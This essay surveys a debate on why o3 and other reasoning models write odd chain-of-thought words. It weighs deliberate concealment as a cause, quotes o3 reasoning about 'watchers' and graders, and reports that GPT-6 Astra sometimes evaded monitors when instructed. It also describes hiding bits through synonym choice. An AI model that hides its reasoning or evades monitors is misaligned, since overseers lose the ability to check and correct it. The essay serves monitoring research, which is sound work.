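1a3orn lists six possible causes of strange reasoning text, which can act together, and suggests what one would expect to see under each:

| Possible cause | Effect of removing the odd words | Other signs |
|---|---|---|
| A better language for reasoning | large loss of accuracy | word frequencies follow the same law as in human languages |
| By-products of success | little or no loss | later tokens hardly depend on the odd words |
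| Clearing the context | some loss | odd words come in long blocks, and less often if the model can use tools |
| Deliberate concealment | no prediction | more odd words where people are likely to check |
| Natural drift | no prediction | penalising odd language costs no accuracy |
| Conflicting habits | no prediction | odd words on unusual questions, with no large rise during training |

If o3 was developing a better language, its odd words would have spread because they let it reason more efficiently. The law in the table is the Zipf–Mandelbrot law, under which the frequency of the $r$-th most common word is roughly proportional to $1/(r+b)^a$, where $a$ and $b$ are constants. Fitting this law is a weak test, since even random typing that includes spaces produces "words" that roughly follow such a law.

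The by-product explanation relies on algorithms such as GRPO rewarding every token of a successful attempt. 1a3orn compares this to an athlete who wins in red socks and then wears them to every important game, and calls such by-products "spandrels", a term from evolutionary biology. In a comment on 1a3orn's post, Schoen quotes a similar observation from Meta's developers about CWM, a model for writing code. They reported that gibberish usually became rarer early in reinforcement learning but could increase later, when some attempts that contained it happened to succeed.

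Evidence is mixed on whether the odd text helps models reason. In *Reasoning models sometimes output illegible chains of thought*, the forum writer Jozdien reports that models did worse when their illegible passages were removed, so the passages seem to have some effect. But illegible reasoning was no more accurate than legible reasoning, and one would expect it to be more accurate if the odd text were a better language for reasoning. Jozdien suggests that the odd tokens may help a little only because the model has learned to reason with them present. Removing text can also disrupt a model's reasoning in itself, as blocking a language can. nostalgebraist later repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1 on a different hosting service and got much less illegible text and higher accuracy, so faulty hosting may have produced some of the original passages.

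A model might also write filler to stop itself from repeating a failed approach, since a hundred tokens of nonsense could make that approach less influential on what it writes next. In one chain of thought, o3 repeated "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim" more than ten times, wrote "Ok I'm going insane" and "Let's step back", and then returned to the question. One transcript can't show that the nonsense helped, because o3 might have recovered sooner without it.

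The word counts are evidence against the idea that models use strange words to hide their thoughts. A model doing this should use such words most when people are likely to be checking for misbehaviour, but "marinade" was about 20% more frequent on science questions than in the alignment tests. 1a3orn also sees no way for a model to develop this habit unless training penalises or rewards the content of its chain of thought.

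A model's vocabulary can drift during training even if the new words don't help it reason, just as the dialect on an isolated island will change over four centuries even if the new dialect is no better than the old one. 1a3orn doubts that drift is the whole explanation, because performance fell slightly when DeepSeek rewarded its model for keeping to one language, though such a small loss is weak evidence.

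The remaining explanation is that a model learns habits that conflict when a question triggers several at once. People experience a conflict like this in the Stroop test, where they struggle to name the colour of the ink when the word "red" is printed in blue. This explanation predicts that odd words appear mainly on unusual questions and do not become much more common during training. But in o3 they became more common during training and were frequent on science questions, a standard kind of problem for a reasoning model.

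Repeated strings of meaningless words therefore seem best explained as by-products. This explanation does not fit "watchers", which had a definite and useful meaning in its context. 1a3orn also suggests that a word could start as a by-product and later acquire a use, in which case no single cause would explain it.

### The dispute over the default

Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research co-wrote both the 2025 study and the post on metagaming. In the comments on *The unintelligibility is ours*, he argues that when a model is rewarded only for outcomes, its words will shift in meaning by default. He does not claim that this produces an entirely new language, and he thinks developers could probably prevent much of the shift with few resources. But he worries that even a modest shift makes it harder for people to notice signs of misbehaviour.

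Schoen attributes the repeated strings mostly to the safety fine-tuning that followed o3's capabilities training. OpenAI did this fine-tuning partly on examples of reasoning text. He says the reasoning was much less degenerate before this stage, which surprised him.

The published excerpts from late in capabilities training are consistent with this. They contain some of the same odd words, but one at a time. For example, o3 wrote that observers "can inspect vantage of conversation", and it inserted "(makes illusions)" into a sentence about its final reward. So o3 was using the strange vocabulary before safety training, although it may not have been producing the loops yet. The excerpts are short and have gaps, so they cannot show how rare the loops were.

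Nostalgebraist and 1a3orn accept that o3 was strange but doubt that other models will become strange by default. Nostalgebraist has read reasoning from many other model families, including Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi. Several of these models are more capable than o3 and probably had more reinforcement learning, yet their reasoning is much closer to ordinary English. Nostalgebraist finds o3's reasoning, even from before its safety training, harder to read than that of any of these models, including DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

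1a3orn adds that o3 and the GPT-5 models may count as only one piece of evidence. If OpenAI trained the later models on reasoning from o3, they could have picked up its unusual words that way. This is a guess about OpenAI's methods, but it would explain why excerpts from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also contain "marinade" and "illusions".

Inheritance less easily explains why GPT-5.3-Codex used more non-Latin script in its reasoning than earlier models. According to OpenAI's system card, quoted in the same discussion, such script made up 0.55% of its reasoning tokens, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5 and 0.012% for a version of GPT-5.2. The foreign words often fitted the meaning of the English sentence around them, and they were more common when the model fell into loops. Schoen could cite this as another model that moved away from ordinary English, though nostalgebraist could reply that it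 is also an OpenAI model.

### Shorthand from human writing

1a3orn's essay also examines a model from outside OpenAI, DeepSeek-V3.2, on puzzles about the order of events named after animals. The model's reasoning became terser as it went on. It dropped verbs such as "is", left out the spaces after commas, and shortened "Dog" to "Dg" and "Fish" to "Fs". DeepSeek had penalised long answers during training, so these changes could look like the start of a more compact language.

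But the abbreviations, which look shorter to a person, did not reduce the number of tokens the model had to write. "Dog" and "Fish" each take one token, while "Dg" and "Fs" take two. When 1a3orn replaced the abbreviations in a 92-token passage with full words, the passage took 89 tokens. The model was probably imitating notes that people write in a hurry.

A typing error in Chinese is evidence that some of the unusual wording comes from people's rough notes. While reasoning, a model wrote 也不知到 instead of 也不知道 ("also don't know"). The last characters sound alike, so they are easy to confuse when typing Chinese by sound on a Latin keyboard. A model that had learned from such notes would sometimes reproduce a typing error, while a language that had evolved for efficiency would have no reason to contain one.

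These observations show that odd-looking text can have human origins, but not that o3's does. DeepSeek also rewarded V3.2 for staying in one language, so V3.2 was not trained on outcomes alone. Shorthand that people invented can still be hard for others to read. One participant in the discussion compares o3's reasoning before safety training to the notes on his phone, which would probably mean little to anyone else.

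### Training pressure on the reasoning text

The dispute is hard to settle because outsiders rarely know whether a developer trained on the reasoning text. A developer can reward readable reasoning directly, as DeepSeek did for R1. It can give the reasoning to the program or model that grades answers, which may influence the reward even if nobody intended it to. It can also fine-tune a new model on tidy reasoning from an earlier one. Even training that only rewards polished final answers can affect the reasoning, because the same network produces both.

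Anthropic's newer Claude models reason in readable English, but Nostalgebraist and Schoen disagree about why. Participants in the discussion report that Anthropic trained directly on reasoning text in its earlier models and said it had stopped with Claude 4.5. The newer models still began by imitating reasoning from the older ones, and Anthropic later found that it had accidentally shown a grader the reasoning of several recent models in some training episodes. Nostalgebraist takes the readable English as a sign that a model which starts reinforcement learning with legible reasoning tends to keep it. Schoen considers it the expected result of so much training pressure.

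Nostalgebraist objects that this reasoning fits any observation and so predicts nothing, because Schoen can count illegible reasoning as support for his view and attribute legible reasoning to a hidden countermeasure by the developer. Training on reasoning also doesn't always make it more readable. By Schoen's own account, OpenAI's safety training made o3's reasoning less readable. Schoen replies that training a model to imitate safety examples has different effects from rewarding it for readable text. He also asks what evidence would change his critics' minds.

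A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the objection weakens the evidence against Schoen. Suppose that, without training on its reasoning, a model has an 80% chance of producing illegible reasoning if Schoen is right and a 20% chance if he is wrong. With such training, the chance is 10% in both cases. If a developer is known not to have trained on the reasoning, legible reasoning is four times as likely if Schoen is wrong (80% against 20%). But if there is a 90% chance that the developer did train on it, the probability of legible reasoning is 83% if Schoen is right and 89% if he is wrong, so observing it favours his critics by a factor of only 1.07.

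So Schoen's view does make predictions, but mainly about models whose training is known. Many models with legible reasoning from different companies would still be evidence against it if the companies had made their choices independently. Twelve such models, each contributing a factor of 1.07, would favour his critics by a factor of about 2.3. The evidence is weaker in practice because developers train on one another's outputs and copy one another's methods.

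The evidence from o3 has the opposite weakness, because it comes from one training run and can show that a shift happens but not how often. Hidden countermeasures are not a problem there, since OpenAI could see from successive versions of the model that the vocabulary changed before safety training. It would help if other developers published word counts from successive versions of a model that they had rewarded only for outcomes. Better still, they could run the same training on two versions of a model, one with tidy reasoning and one without, to test nostalgebraist's explanation.

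### GPT-6 Astra and harder monitoring

More recent reports from OpenAI concern *monitorability*, which is how well an observer can tell what a model is doing, such as whether it is about to cause harm. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September, says that Astra is harder to monitor through its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI's researchers instructed it to evade their monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

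Astra's lower monitorability is not evidence for Schoen's view about shifting meanings. A model can leave out an incriminating step while writing in ordinary English, and OpenAI's overview does not attribute the decline to unusual words. It says the company has seen no evidence of hidden messages in innocent-looking text.

Deliberate concealment seemed the least likely cause of o3's unusual words. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that frontier models had little ability to control their reasoning text, which would have made concealment difficult. By September, Astra had more of that ability. In November, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026) reported that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can both increase it. Lack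 of control is therefore no longer a strong argument against concealment, although a model that can control its reasoning text will not necessarily use that ability to hide anything.

A model may also need to write down less of its reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that a standard transformer can carry out only a limited number of sequential steps before it writes a token, so any long calculation has to pass through the text, though it adds that this does not guarantee that people can understand the text. Pachocki and colleagues found that models which predict text better, and models with certain architectural changes, can do more reasoning without a chain of thought. They expect future models to become harder to monitor, though they call their measures imperfect.

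According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), Astra uses looped transformers, which pass activations through the same layers several times before the model writes a token. This allows more steps without text. The safety experts Fortune interviewed were more worried about other companies taking the method further than about Astra itself. Thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's later finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors in some tests.

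### New meanings and new concepts

o3 used "watchers" to mean "whoever may be checking". 1a3orn points out that nine-year-olds can invent more new language than this in five minutes. People already know what it is to be observed and judged, so anyone who learns what o3 means by "watchers" can follow its sentences. The same is true of "scoreboard".

"Redwood" is a slightly better candidate, because no single English word covers everything o3 seems to have used it for. But Schoen and Nitishinskaya could describe the category in a short phrase, so people can understand it. People also often form new categories and reuse old words for them. For example, researchers lacked a word for reasoning about graders that exist outside a test's story, so they borrowed "metagaming" from tabletop games, where it means using knowledge that a player has but the character does not.

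Schoen found that o3 increasingly used "autop", as in "autop grader", during capabilities training. He thinks it may be shorthand for various parts of the software that runs and scores tests. A model that practises in such software for long enough can learn facts about it that nobody has published, so some of what o3 learned about its graders may be absent from human writing. Such facts would be new, but of a familiar and less interesting kind, like what a new employee learns about the office printer.

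Nobody has shown that o3 used "vantage", "marinade" or "illusions" with a consistent meaning, and they may have none. A model could also attach a private meaning to an ordinary word. A commenter on 1a3orn's first post notes that a choice among eight near-synonyms, such as a "robust", "sound" or "reasonable" plan, can carry three bits of information. A thousand such choices could carry 375 bytes without looking odd. 1a3orn replies that these words already differ in meaning, so a model has little reason to build a second code on top of them.

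Researchers could test whether an unusual word stands for a new concept by replacing it with the best plain-English description they can find and letting the model continue. If the model's answers stay the same, the word was probably another name for something people can already describe. If the answers get worse with the description, but not with an arbitrary new label that the model has learned to use in the same way as the word, the description is incomplete. People could then learn the word from examples, as the four grandmasters learned AlphaZero's plans. If they consistently predicted the word's use better than people who had only the description, o3's vocabulary would contain something that people had not been able to express in existing English words.
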